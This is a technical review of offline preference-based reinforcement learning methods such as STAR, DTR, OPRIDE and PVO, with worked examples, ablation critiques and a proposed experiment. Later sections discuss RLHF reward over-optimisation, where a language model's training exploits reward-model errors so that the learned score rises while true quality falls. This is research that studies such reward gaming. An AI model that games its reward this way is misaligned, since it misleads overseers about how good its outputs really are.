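$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

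where $Q_\theta$ is the ordinary critic. Writing out the divergence and dropping a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$ gives

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)+\eta\,Q_\xi(s,a)-\eta\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The penalty adds a fraction of the cautious estimate to the ordinary one, plus a small bonus for randomness. With the listed setting of $\eta = 0.1$, it can correct only modest errors. Suppose the cautious estimate is 100 for the recorded command and 20 for the unrecorded kick, which are their true values. If the ordinary critic's estimates are 100 and 105, the totals are 110 and 107, so the recorded command ranks higher. If the critic's estimate for the kick is 130, the kick's total is 132 and it ranks higher instead.

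Even this assumes that $Q_\xi$ estimates the kick's value correctly, although training never fits that value. When a task has a short list of possible actions, STAR limits the reference policy to the recorded ones. With continuous motor commands, the reference policy also depends on $Q_\xi$'s predictions for unrecorded commands.

STAR's theorem applies only to value estimates. It shows that, with finitely many states and actions, bootstrapping from recorded actions gives values no higher than standard Q-learning does, and equal values if the data contain every state and action. Both calculations use the same reward, so STAR's values can still be too high if the labels are. The policy penalty treats all labels as correct, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are constants, so STAR applies two regularisers without coupling them.

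### What the overestimation figures measure

Bai and colleagues measured overestimation on Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, using 100 comparisons. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the policy earned under the true reward. STAR's estimates were 7% too high. The estimates were 32% too high for SURF, which adds machine-generated labels to the comparisons, and 25% too high for MRN, which trains its reward model in a nested optimisation meant to improve the Q-function.

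They credit the policy penalty with this improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the other penalty. The value estimates use the learned reward and the returns use the true one, so the gap between them includes both reward and value errors. The gap also depends on a constant in the learned reward that preference comparisons can't determine, which shifts every estimate. Since these episodes all have the same length, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Smoothing may also have lowered the estimates, because it narrows the range of the learned rewards.

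### Do the two repairs reinforce each other?

An ablation, which tests a method with parts removed, gives better evidence about each penalty. Bai and colleagues ran STAR with both penalties, with each alone and with neither. Scores are returns for Cheetah Run and success rates in per cent for the other two tasks, which use a robot arm.

| Task | Neither | Reward penalty only | Policy penalty only | Both | Sum of single gains | Joint gain |
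|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 | 205.9 | 222.0 |
| Window Open | 10.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 71.2 | 55.0 |
| Sweep Into | 41.6 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 | 27.9 | 39.6 |

Each penalty helped on every task, and combining them helped most. The joint gain exceeded the sum of the single gains by 16.1 on Cheetah Run and 11.7 on Sweep Into, but fell short of it by 16.2 on Window Open. The earlier example of a choice between two paths can produce either pattern, depending on whether each error alone is enough to cause the wrong choice.

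The interaction on Cheetah Run also depends on how we measure it. In relative terms, the reward penalty alone multiplied the score by 1.18 and the policy penalty alone by 1.24. Multiplying the two effects would give a score of 718.5, slightly above the actual 713.5, so the apparent synergy disappears.

It is also unclear whether the interactions are larger than chance would produce. Each interaction combines four averages, each over five runs, so its standard error is about 0.89 times the standard deviation across runs. On Sweep Into, the interaction exceeds two standard errors only if that standard deviation is below about 6.5 percentage points.

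Even a reliable positive interaction between the penalties would be a reason to use both, but not evidence for coupling, because they share no information in any version tested. The tasks were also online, so the robot could try an overrated action and the judge could label new behaviour.

The online results compare STAR with one method that does link the two stages, MRN, which passes information from the Q-function to the reward model. Across six tasks, MRN averaged 70% of the score that SAC achieved with the true reward, while STAR averaged 94%. The link was not enough to make MRN the better method, though the algorithms also differ in other ways.

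### STAR on fixed data

Bai and colleagues ran their offline tests with the human labels that Kim and colleagues collected, using 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset. They claim an average improvement of 29.7% over the best existing methods on the locomotion and maze tasks, but their own scores show a much smaller lead over DTR, the strongest competitor on those tasks.

| Tasks | Plain reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL | DTR | STAR |
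|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four locomotion datasets | 62.43 | 83.72 | 79.13 | 88.66 | 91.52 |
| Four maze datasets | 20.16 | 49.35 | 16.72 | 55.85 | 58.67 |
| Four robot-arm datasets | 72.81 | 74.66 | 79.3 | 74.26 | 77.0 |

STAR outperforms DTR by 3.2% on locomotion and 5.0% on the mazes. Its lead on individual mazes is 0.9 to 4.7 points, which is smaller than STAR's standard deviation of 10 to 17. IPL outperforms STAR on the robot-arm datasets.

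It is also unclear how much the two penalties contributed to these scores. The printed offline procedure refers to the preference loss without smoothing and the policy objective without the KL term. These references may be mistakes, but anyone who followed the procedure literally would leave out both penalties. The text also says that the offline policy is learned by weighted imitation of recorded actions, as in implicit Q-learning.

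### Imitation first, value estimates later

DTR, from Tu and colleagues, restrains the policy with whole recorded trajectories. Its policy is a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent steps and a target for the total reward still to come. During training, the target is the sum of the labelled rewards over the rest of the recorded trajectory. Given a high target, the network therefore tends to imitate trajectories with high totals. In the earlier stitching example, it would take the recorded route through $s_3$ instead of the mislabelled shortcut.

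Imitation of this kind is poor at stitching, so Tu and colleagues add a Q-function. The policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t,\hat a_t)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{\text{average of }|Q|}\times\frac{\text{step}}{\text{total steps}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}$ is the imitation loss and $\hat a_t$ is the policy's own action. Training starts as pure imitation, and the Q-function gains influence at a steady rate.

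When the robot acts, the policy proposes five actions, using targets from half to twice the highest total reward in the dataset, and executes the one with the highest Q-value. This choice can still favour an action whose Q-value is too high. But if the errors in the five Q-values are independent with standard deviation 1, the largest error is only 1.2 on average.

Tu and colleagues train three reward models, stopping once accuracy on the comparisons passes 96.8%, which also keeps the reward gaps from growing indefinitely. They then normalise each model's rewards before averaging them. Suppose two models' rewards both average zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and the models give a hop rewards of 0.2 and −1. The plain average is −0.4, because the second model's rewards are on a larger scale. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, the rewards become 2 and −1, which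 average 0.5.

Disagreement between reward models pulls a label towards the dataset average but not below it. If two normalised models score a hop at 2 and −2, its label is 0, the same as an ordinary step, whereas a pessimistic label would be lower.

Across nine locomotion datasets with crowdworkers' labels, DTR averaged 82.88, compared with 73.29 for implicit Q-learning with a learned reward and 77.42 for FTB, which generates improved trajectories with a diffusion model. A single Hopper dataset, on which DTR scored 90.7 and FTB 61.9, accounts for 59% of DTR's lead over FTB. Tu and colleagues also adjusted $\eta_{\max}$ for each task, using values from 0.1 to 3 on locomotion and as low as 0.001 for a simulated hand opening a door. Someone who cannot test policies before deployment has no direct way to make these adjustments.

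### An offline ablation

Tu and colleagues also tested their two additions separately, on fixed data. The table gives the average over the nine locomotion datasets.

| Reward labels | Constant weight on the Q-function | Rising weight |
|---|---|---|
| Not normalised | 78.32 | 80.30 |
| Normalised | 79.63 | 82.88 |

Regularising both the reward and the policy gains an average of 4.56 points, while the gains from regularising each alone add up to 3.29. The difference, an interaction of about 1.3 points on average, is positive on six datasets and negative on three, ranging from −11.6 on one Hopper dataset to 13.0 on one Walker2d dataset. Without that Walker2d dataset, the average interaction would be slightly negative.

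When Tu and colleagues used the true rewards, the rising weight performed about as well as before, but normalisation lowered the average score significantly. They suggest that normalising exact rewards makes the value estimates less accurate. Another possible reason is that normalisation may subtract the average reward, which can make an early fall look attractive on Walker2d and Hopper. Normalisation therefore helps only when it removes more error than it adds.

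The constant might also explain why normalisation helped some algorithms more than others. It raised TD3+BC's average with learned rewards from 51.86 to 64.08, but implicit Q-learning's only from 73.29 to 74.24. Suppose the learned rewards are all close to 0.91, and two actions have values of 90 and 92. TD3+BC divides values by their average absolute value, 91, so with $\alpha = 2.5$ the difference between the actions contributes only 0.055 to the objective, and the imitation term dominates. Subtracting 0.91 from every reward changes the values to −1 and 1, and the difference then contributes 5. Implicit Q-learning weights actions by $Q - V$, so the constant cancels.

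Preference Transformer, the reward model that takes earlier steps into account, showed a reward error in these experiments that was unrelated to scarce labels. The model learned from 200-step segments, and for most of a 712-step Hopper episode its rewards rose and fell with a period of 200 steps. They also barely changed when the robot landed or fell. A plain network tracked those events much better, so Tu and colleagues used plain networks.

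### A lower discount where value estimates disagree

OPRIDE, from Yang and colleagues, restrains values according to reward uncertainty by lowering the discount factor where value functions trained on different reward models disagree most. Each reward model learns from its own resample of the comparisons, and the lower discount applies to a fixed share of each training batch. Values between 0.7 and 0.8 worked well.

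If a step earns 1 and leads to a state worth 100, its value is 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 81 with 0.8. The deduction is 19% of the next state's value for every transition above the cut-off, however much the reward models disagree. Because the cut-off is relative to the batch, some transitions are always above it, even if the reward models nearly agree everywhere.

The direction of the change depends on the sign of the values. Suppose we subtract 2 from every reward, so that the step earns −1 and the next state is worth −100. The new rewards fit the comparisons equally well, but lowering the discount factor to 0.8 raises the step's value from −100 to −81, which makes the method optimistic about uncertain transitions. Yang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which avoids this problem.

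OPRIDE also chooses which recorded trajectories to show a judge. It picks the pair for which two value functions give the most different estimates of the difference in value. If one function values two trajectories at 60 and 50 and the other values them at 45 and 55, the estimated differences are 10 and −10, which are 20 apart. Adding a constant to either function does not change this result.

With ten questions per task, Yang and colleagues compared several versions on seven robot-arm tasks. The averages below come from their individual scores.

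| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 45.8 |
| Random questions, lowered reward labels | 46.6 |
| Random questions, lower discount | 58.1 |
| Questions chosen by disagreement, lower discount | 56.8 |
| OPRIDE's questions, lower discount | 83.5 |

Choosing better questions accounts for 25.4 points of OPRIDE's lead over random questions with lowered labels, and the lower discount accounts for 11.5. Most of the improvement is therefore possible only when a judge can still answer questions.

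To assess coupling, the relevant comparison is between the two versions with random questions, one with lowered labels (Hu and colleagues' sequential pessimism) and one with a lower discount. The lower discount did better on six of the seven tasks. However, it also makes the program less dependent on distant predictions, which could help even if the disagreement were no guide to reward errors. Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns how to choose questions with confidence sets and doesn't cover the discount rule.

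### Fitting differences between segments

PVO changes the way the critic learns from the reward model. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, start from the fact that comparisons constrain differences between segment totals much better than they constrain single steps. An ordinary critic nevertheless tries to match every step's label. PVO replaces the ordinary loss with a value alignment loss over pairs of segments,

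$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t b(s^0_t,a^0_t)-\sum_t b(s^1_t,a^1_t)\Big)^2\Big],\qquad b(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $b$ is the Bellman residual from the earlier analysis, with $V$ as the estimate for the next state. The residuals now only have to add up to the same total in each segment, instead of being zero at each step.

Suppose the reward label for one step in a 25-step segment is 1 too high. An ordinary critic that fits its targets overvalues that step by 1. PVO could instead spread the extra reward over the segment, adding 0.04 to each step. A stitched path that uses only the mislabelled step would then gain 0.04 instead of 1. Kang and Oh hypothesise that this kind of smoothing explains their results.

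The loss doesn't require such spreading, because a critic that matches every label exactly has zero residuals and therefore zero value alignment loss. Which solution the program finds depends on the network and the training. If the segments overlap in many different ways, there are fewer ways to spread an error while still matching all their totals. And if the high label is correct, spreading it makes the program undervalue a good step.

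Another consequence is that PVO's values have no fixed level. Adding the same number to $Q$ and $V$ everywhere changes both segment totals equally, so the loss stays the same. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether PVO's estimates are too high overall, as only the differences between them affect the policy.

In theory, halving PVO's error takes four times as many comparisons and four times as many unlabelled trajectories, whereas APPO needs sixteen times as many trajectories. But PVO needs a stronger coverage assumption. Its theoretical version has no pessimism, so the data must cover every policy the program might return. The practical version is kept conservative by methods from implicit Q-learning, with an expectile for $V$ and weighted imitation for the policy.

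Kang and Oh tested PVO on eight robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 scripted comparisons, and it had the highest average success rate among six methods, including APPO. They also replaced the critic's ordinary loss with the value alignment loss in implicit Q-learning, TD3+BC and XQL, and all three improved with 1,000 comparisons. This is a cleaner test than a comparison of whole methods, because only the critic's loss changes. But it doesn't show that the benefit comes from handling reward errors, since the new loss might help just as much with true rewards.

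### How much reward information the value stage uses

The table orders the methods by what value and policy learning use from the reward stage, starting with the least.

| Method | Restraint on the reward | Restraint on values or policy | What the value and policy stage uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Smoothed preference labels | Penalty for leaving a cautious reference policy | The reward of each step |
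| DTR | Early stopping and a normalised average of three models | Imitation of recorded trajectories, with a rising weight on the Q-function | Step rewards and their totals over recorded trajectories |
| PVO | None beyond the usual fit | Expectile and weighted imitation | Differences between segment totals |
| OPRIDE | Average of several models | Lower discount where value estimates disagree | Step rewards and the disagreement that different reward models cause |

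Only OPRIDE is a coupled fix in the sense used here, because its restraint responds to reward uncertainty. When it can request comparisons, its value functions also influence the reward models by determining which comparisons they receive. PVO accounts for the kind of uncertainty that comparisons leave but not the amount, so its loss treats a segment that the judge saw fifty times the same as one that was never compared. In DTR, uncertainty affects the labels through the averaging, but not the restraint on the policy.

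### An experiment that would isolate coupling

None of these experiments changes the link between the stages while holding everything else constant. A suitable test would use one behaviour dataset, one fixed preference dataset, one reward ensemble and one offline algorithm. It would compare versions with the same average penalty:

- **Separate:** the penalty doesn't depend on reward uncertainty.
- **Sequential:** the program lowers each label according to the ensemble's disagreement, then trains as usual.
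- **Coupled:** the program penalises each policy according to how much the ensemble disagrees about that policy's total value.
- **Shuffled:** the same as the coupled version, but with the disagreement values randomly reassigned among transitions.

If the coupled version does no better than the shuffled one, its advantage comes from the general effect of the penalty rather than from information about the reward. If it beats the shuffled version but only matches the sequential one, reward uncertainty is useful, but lowering the labels is enough. Only beating the sequential version would show a benefit from coupling. Repeating the test with true rewards and the same penalties would help show whether any such benefit comes from handling reward errors.

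The test should use tasks where a better reward could improve performance. The box-closing task in Kang and Oh's APPO tests is a good candidate, because implicit Q-learning did far better there with true rewards than with learned ones. The test would also need more runs than usual. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two versions' average scores has a standard error of 6.3 points with five runs each. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 32 runs of each version, or about four runs of each version on each of eight tasks.

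## Where wrong rewards do little harm, and where caution backfires

On many standard datasets, wrong rewards don't lead to bad policies, although the argument for repairing reward errors assumes they do. Shin and colleagues took 17 offline datasets, replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies on the altered data. The returns below come from advantage-weighted regression, an algorithm that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with better estimated outcomes. "Medium" data come from a partly trained controller.

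| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

The policy trained on HalfCheetah's medium data kept 97% of its score when every reward was set to the average. On four of the five Hopper datasets, policies trained with the constant reward scored higher than those trained with the true one, though each figure averages only three runs.

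When all rewards are zero, no action looks better than another, so this algorithm copies the data, which is enough if the data are good. On Hopper, a constant positive reward also favours staying upright, which probably explains why training with the average reward worked better than training with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets.

To find tasks where the reward matters, Shin and colleagues divided the drop from the true-reward score to the best of the other three scores by the drop to the worst. For the medium-sized maze, this is $(134.6-44.8)/(134.6-30.5)$, or 86%. Using a threshold of 20%, they kept two mazes, the traffic task, a kitchen task and HalfCheetah with random data. The last two are doubtful because HalfCheetah is right at the threshold and the kitchen percentages don't follow from the printed scores. One of the rejected kitchen tasks has a printed drop of 16.7%, but the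 drop should be zero because the constant reward outscored the true one.

A small drop can also mean that the algorithm's score was already low with the true reward, so it had little room to fall. On HalfCheetah's expert data, the algorithm scored only 467.8 with the true reward, far below its score on the medium data.

Given these results, high scores in later work on the same kinds of data, including the locomotion tests of STAR and DTR, don't by themselves show that a method learned a good reward. A low score can still reveal a bad reward, because a learned reward can be worse than none. Kim and colleagues' standard reward model did badly on one Hopper dataset, and running the same algorithm with zero rewards would show whether the learned reward was worse than no reward.

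### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. They used three wrong rewards: zero, a random number for each transition, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On Hopper, policies trained on the reversed reward often did better at the task than policies trained by plain imitation.

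Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Recording on Hopper and Walker2d stops when the robot falls, so bad trajectories tend to be short. For the wrong-reward runs, they also removed the final transitions that mark a fall. The data then doesn't cover what follows, so a pessimistic algorithm gives it a very low value.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so the worst possible value is −100. The data contain a fast walk that earns 0.5 per step, a slow shuffle that earns 0.4, and a lunge that earns 0.5 per step but ends in a fall after 100 steps.

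| Behaviour | True value | Zero rewards, worst value after the fall | Reversed rewards, worst value after the fall | Reversed rewards, zero after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walk | 50 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Slow shuffle | 40 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Lunge | 31.7 | −36.6 | −68.3 | −31.7 |

If the data contain only the fast walk and the lunge, a pessimistic program chooses the walk whether the rewards are zero or reversed. If the shuffle is also available, it ties with the walk under zero rewards and beats it under reversed rewards. Avoiding the lunge requires pessimism about the end of the record. The last column shows that if the program instead counts a fall as the end of all rewards, the lunge looks best under reversed rewards.

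Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi;\tilde r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi;c)\le 0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $c(s,a)$ is 1 for state-action pairs outside the data and 0 for the rest. The learned policy is then nearly the best one if the data also have what they call a positive bias: every policy that nearly solves this problem, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, must also do well under the true reward. Data from an optimal policy meet this condition, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Data from poor policies can meet it too, if longer trajectories are better ones.

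The experiments mostly fit this account. On Hopper's random and medium data and Walker2d's medium data, where longer trajectories had much higher returns, the two provably pessimistic algorithms generally did well with wrong rewards. On Hopper and Walker2d data from many different controllers, algorithms generally did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones, because there were many ways to stay upright. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't distinguish better episodes from worse ones, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

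The algorithm also mattered. Wrong rewards affected implicit Q-learning less than conservative Q-learning. Li and colleagues say that conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on all the Walker2d datasets, but elsewhere they report that every algorithm achieved expert-level scores on Walker2d's expert data. The decision transformer, the type of network that DTR uses, was mostly insensitive to the reward. They suggest that this may be because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns.

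They propose estimating a dataset's bias by training with all three wrong rewards. If $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true return among the three resulting policies, the estimate is

$$\frac{J^*}{J^*-J_{\text{worst}}}.$$

If the best return is 100, the bias is 5 when the worst policy earns 80 and 1 when it earns nothing. If the worst policy matches or beats the best estimate, the bias counts as infinite.

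Staying within the data doesn't protect against every error in a learned reward. In the earlier stitching example, every step on the overrated path was in the data. More recent results also show that the reward can matter a great deal, as in Kang and Oh's box-closing task.

### Giving unlabelled steps the lowest reward

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) deliberately used wrong rewards in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They had a small dataset with numeric rewards and a large one without any. They shifted the reward scale so that its lowest possible value was zero, then set every missing reward to zero rather than predicting it. This is the extreme form of Hu and colleagues' method of lowering uncertain labels.

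Giving unlabelled transitions a reward of zero does little harm if the labelled transitions are a random sample of all the data. If 1% have labels, the average reward recorded for each movement is about 1% of its true reward. Because this factor is the same for every movement, the ranking of policies stays the same. The program also has a hundred times as much data on how the robot moves as it would with the labelled transitions alone.

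The ranking can change when some movements have labels more often than others. Suppose a stride is worth 1 and appears 100 times with a label and 900 times without one. A hop is worth 0.4 and appears 100 times with a label and 100 times without one. If missing labels count as 0, the average label is 0.1 for the stride and 0.2 for the hop, so the program now ranks the hop higher.

In Yu and colleagues' theorem, this reward bias grows in proportion to the effective horizon, $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, while the sampling error from having too few transitions grows in proportion to $H^2$. More data reduces only the sampling error, so adding many transitions with wrong rewards can be worthwhile in a long task.

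Zero labels can be safer than predicted ones because a zero label never overstates a reward. It therefore cannot draw the policy toward an action the way an inflated prediction can.

The table gives their Hopper scores, averaged over ten runs. Each test had 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels added | True labels added |
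|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Adding unlabelled data with all rewards set to zero helped in five of the seven tests. The score fell when medium data were added to labelled expert data, but using the true rewards gave almost the same result, so the drop came from the extra data rather than the zero rewards.

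When the labelled data were medium and the unlabelled data random, caution about rewards backfired. Adding the unlabelled transitions raised the score by about 10 points with their true rewards, but lowered it by about 19 with their rewards set to zero. Yu and colleagues largely fixed this by keeping only the unlabelled transitions with high conservative value estimates, which raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2.

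Yu and colleagues also tested a learned reward model. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the policy scored 82.7 with rewards of zero on the unlabelled data and 83.1 with true rewards. With predicted rewards it scored 0.0, worse than the 17.2 it reached without the unlabelled data. The researchers suspect that the reward model couldn't generalise from so few labels.

The method is harder to use with comparisons, which don't determine a lowest reward. A researcher could assign the lowest fitted reward to every movement outside the preference dataset. In the earlier example, with 5,000 recorded hops but none that had been compared, this would keep the program from choosing to hop because of a guessed reward. But it would also keep the program from hopping if hopping were the best gait.

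### Whole responses and single tokens

Some methods for training language models, including the basic form of VPO, treat a whole response as one action, so there is no bootstrapping and only reward error remains. Other methods treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. The reward model scores the finished response, and a critic estimates that score from the text so far. The critic's estimates can introduce value errors, and if the reward model overrates a response, the estimates for the text leading up to it also rise.

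*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this token-by-token setting. The method isn't fully offline, because the language model writes new responses throughout training, but the reward model and its preference data stay fixed. The language model can therefore produce text unlike anything the reward model learned from, and no judge corrects the scores that text receives.

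Let $\beta(a|s)$ be the probability that token $a$ follows text $s$ in the reward model's training data. The method calculates the critic's target as

$$y(s,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if }\beta(a|s)>0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. In practice, one network predicts both the reward and $\beta$, and the program treats a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001.

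Suppose a text can continue with either of two tokens. The supported token leads to a response that the reward model scores at 2, while the unsupported token leads to one that it scores at 6 but whose true quality is −1. An ordinary critic assigns a higher value to the unsupported token. Dai and colleagues set the value of unsupported tokens to −15, so the supported token has the higher value.

While the policy picks the unsupported token 20% of the time, the value of the text so far is $0.8\times2+0.2\times(-15)=-1.4$. Once the policy stops picking it, the value returns to 2. Dai and colleagues prove that any policy that uses only supported tokens keeps its ordinary values for those tokens. By contrast, a penalty for moving away from the starting model also affects responses that the reward model can score accurately.

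One test of whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores used a larger reward model in place of human judges. It paired responses from training with responses from the starting model. The small reward model agreed with the large one on 76% of pairs when the response from training contained only supported tokens, and on 58% when it contained unsupported ones. Two repeat runs gave 72% against 62% and 75% against 59%. Unsupported tokens are therefore a useful warning sign, but the small model still disagreed with the large one on about a quarter of the pairs without them.

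Dai and colleagues compared their behaviour-supported method with five others, including two that used ensembles of four reward models. The learned reward and the large model's score both kept rising under their method, while under most of the others the learned reward kept rising but the large model's score eventually fell. In a separate test, the language model GPT-4o judged the responses. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the starting model.

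| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behaviour-supported | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The learned reward rose under all three methods, so it gave no warning that ordinary training had begun to make the responses worse.

The method also addresses a weakness of the robot algorithms, whose value penalties depend on the behaviour dataset, by basing its penalty on the reward model's training data. However, a program could get the same values by ending each response at its first unsupported token and giving it the lowest reward. This lowers labels before learning values, so the results don't show that a more elaborate link between reward and policy is necessary.

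### Cautious training followed by online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper, claim that offline caution can increase the exploitation of reward errors when training later continues online. Their experiment had three stages:

1. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on general chat preferences, using direct preference optimisation. Three versions had caution settings $\beta$ of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.
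2. They trained three small reward models on resamples of the same kind of preference data.
3. They trained each version further on school mathematics problems to raise the average score from the reward models, and tracked how many answers were correct.

Each response counted as one action and there was no critic, so the experiment concerns reward error alone.

To measure exploitation, they divided the learned reward and the accuracy each by the size of its starting value, and took the gap as the reward ratio minus the accuracy ratio. Total damage is the area under the gap wherever it is positive. It rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

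Caution and damage therefore have a perfect rank correlation, but three results have only six possible orders, so this order would have a one in six chance of occurring even if caution had no effect. An exact test on three points cannot give the reported $p<0.05$. The paper also reports only one damage figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

The measure itself is questionable. The gap was negative for most of training, which by Sahoo and colleagues' own definition means that accuracy had risen more, relative to its starting value, than the learned reward had. They instead interpret it as the learned reward overstating true performance. For the least cautious version, the gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula would then divide by about 0.00000012, and a later accuracy of 36% would give a gap of that size.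 The damage figure excludes negative gaps, so it does not count such an improvement.

The three versions also differed in the online stage, where the penalty for moving away from the offline policy was proportional to $\beta$. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of cautious offline training from the effect of a stronger online penalty.

Sahoo and colleagues propose that caution narrows the range of responses, that the reward models disagree more about this narrow range, and that online training exploits the disagreement. Disagreement rose with caution, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, but most of that rise came between the first two settings, whereas most of the rise in damage came between the last two. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are, stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 across all three settings. In the appendix, they derive that entropy rises with $\beta$,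 which contradicts the claim the derivation is meant to prove.

Still, a narrowly trained policy could plausibly give later training less variety to learn from. A better test would change $\beta$ only in the offline stage, use more settings with several runs each, and report accuracy directly. Yu and colleagues' Hopper result is stronger evidence that caution can backfire, because they compared true and zero labels on the same transitions.

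### When reward errors should matter most

If pessimism keeps a policy within the data, a wrong reward can only lead to a bad choice among the policies that the data support. The loss cannot exceed the difference in true return between the best and worst of these policies, which is small when the data come from a consistent expert. In HalfCheetah's mixture of medium and expert data, trajectories of the same length have scores from 0 to nearly 100, so a wrong reward could lower the score by nearly 100 points. Li and colleagues found that performance on this dataset fell as the reward moved further from the true one.

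Reward errors should therefore matter most when the data contain many ways to keep an episode going, some much better than others, and trajectory length doesn't show which are better. They should also matter when the user wants something other than what the data collectors wanted, as with the counter-clockwise circuits in Shin and colleagues' maze.

Only reward errors that change the ranking of policies do harm, and a penalty based on the behaviour data may miss them, as with the uncompared hops. If training can generate new behaviour, as with language models, the policy may move well beyond the data the reward model learned from, and the limit on the loss no longer holds.
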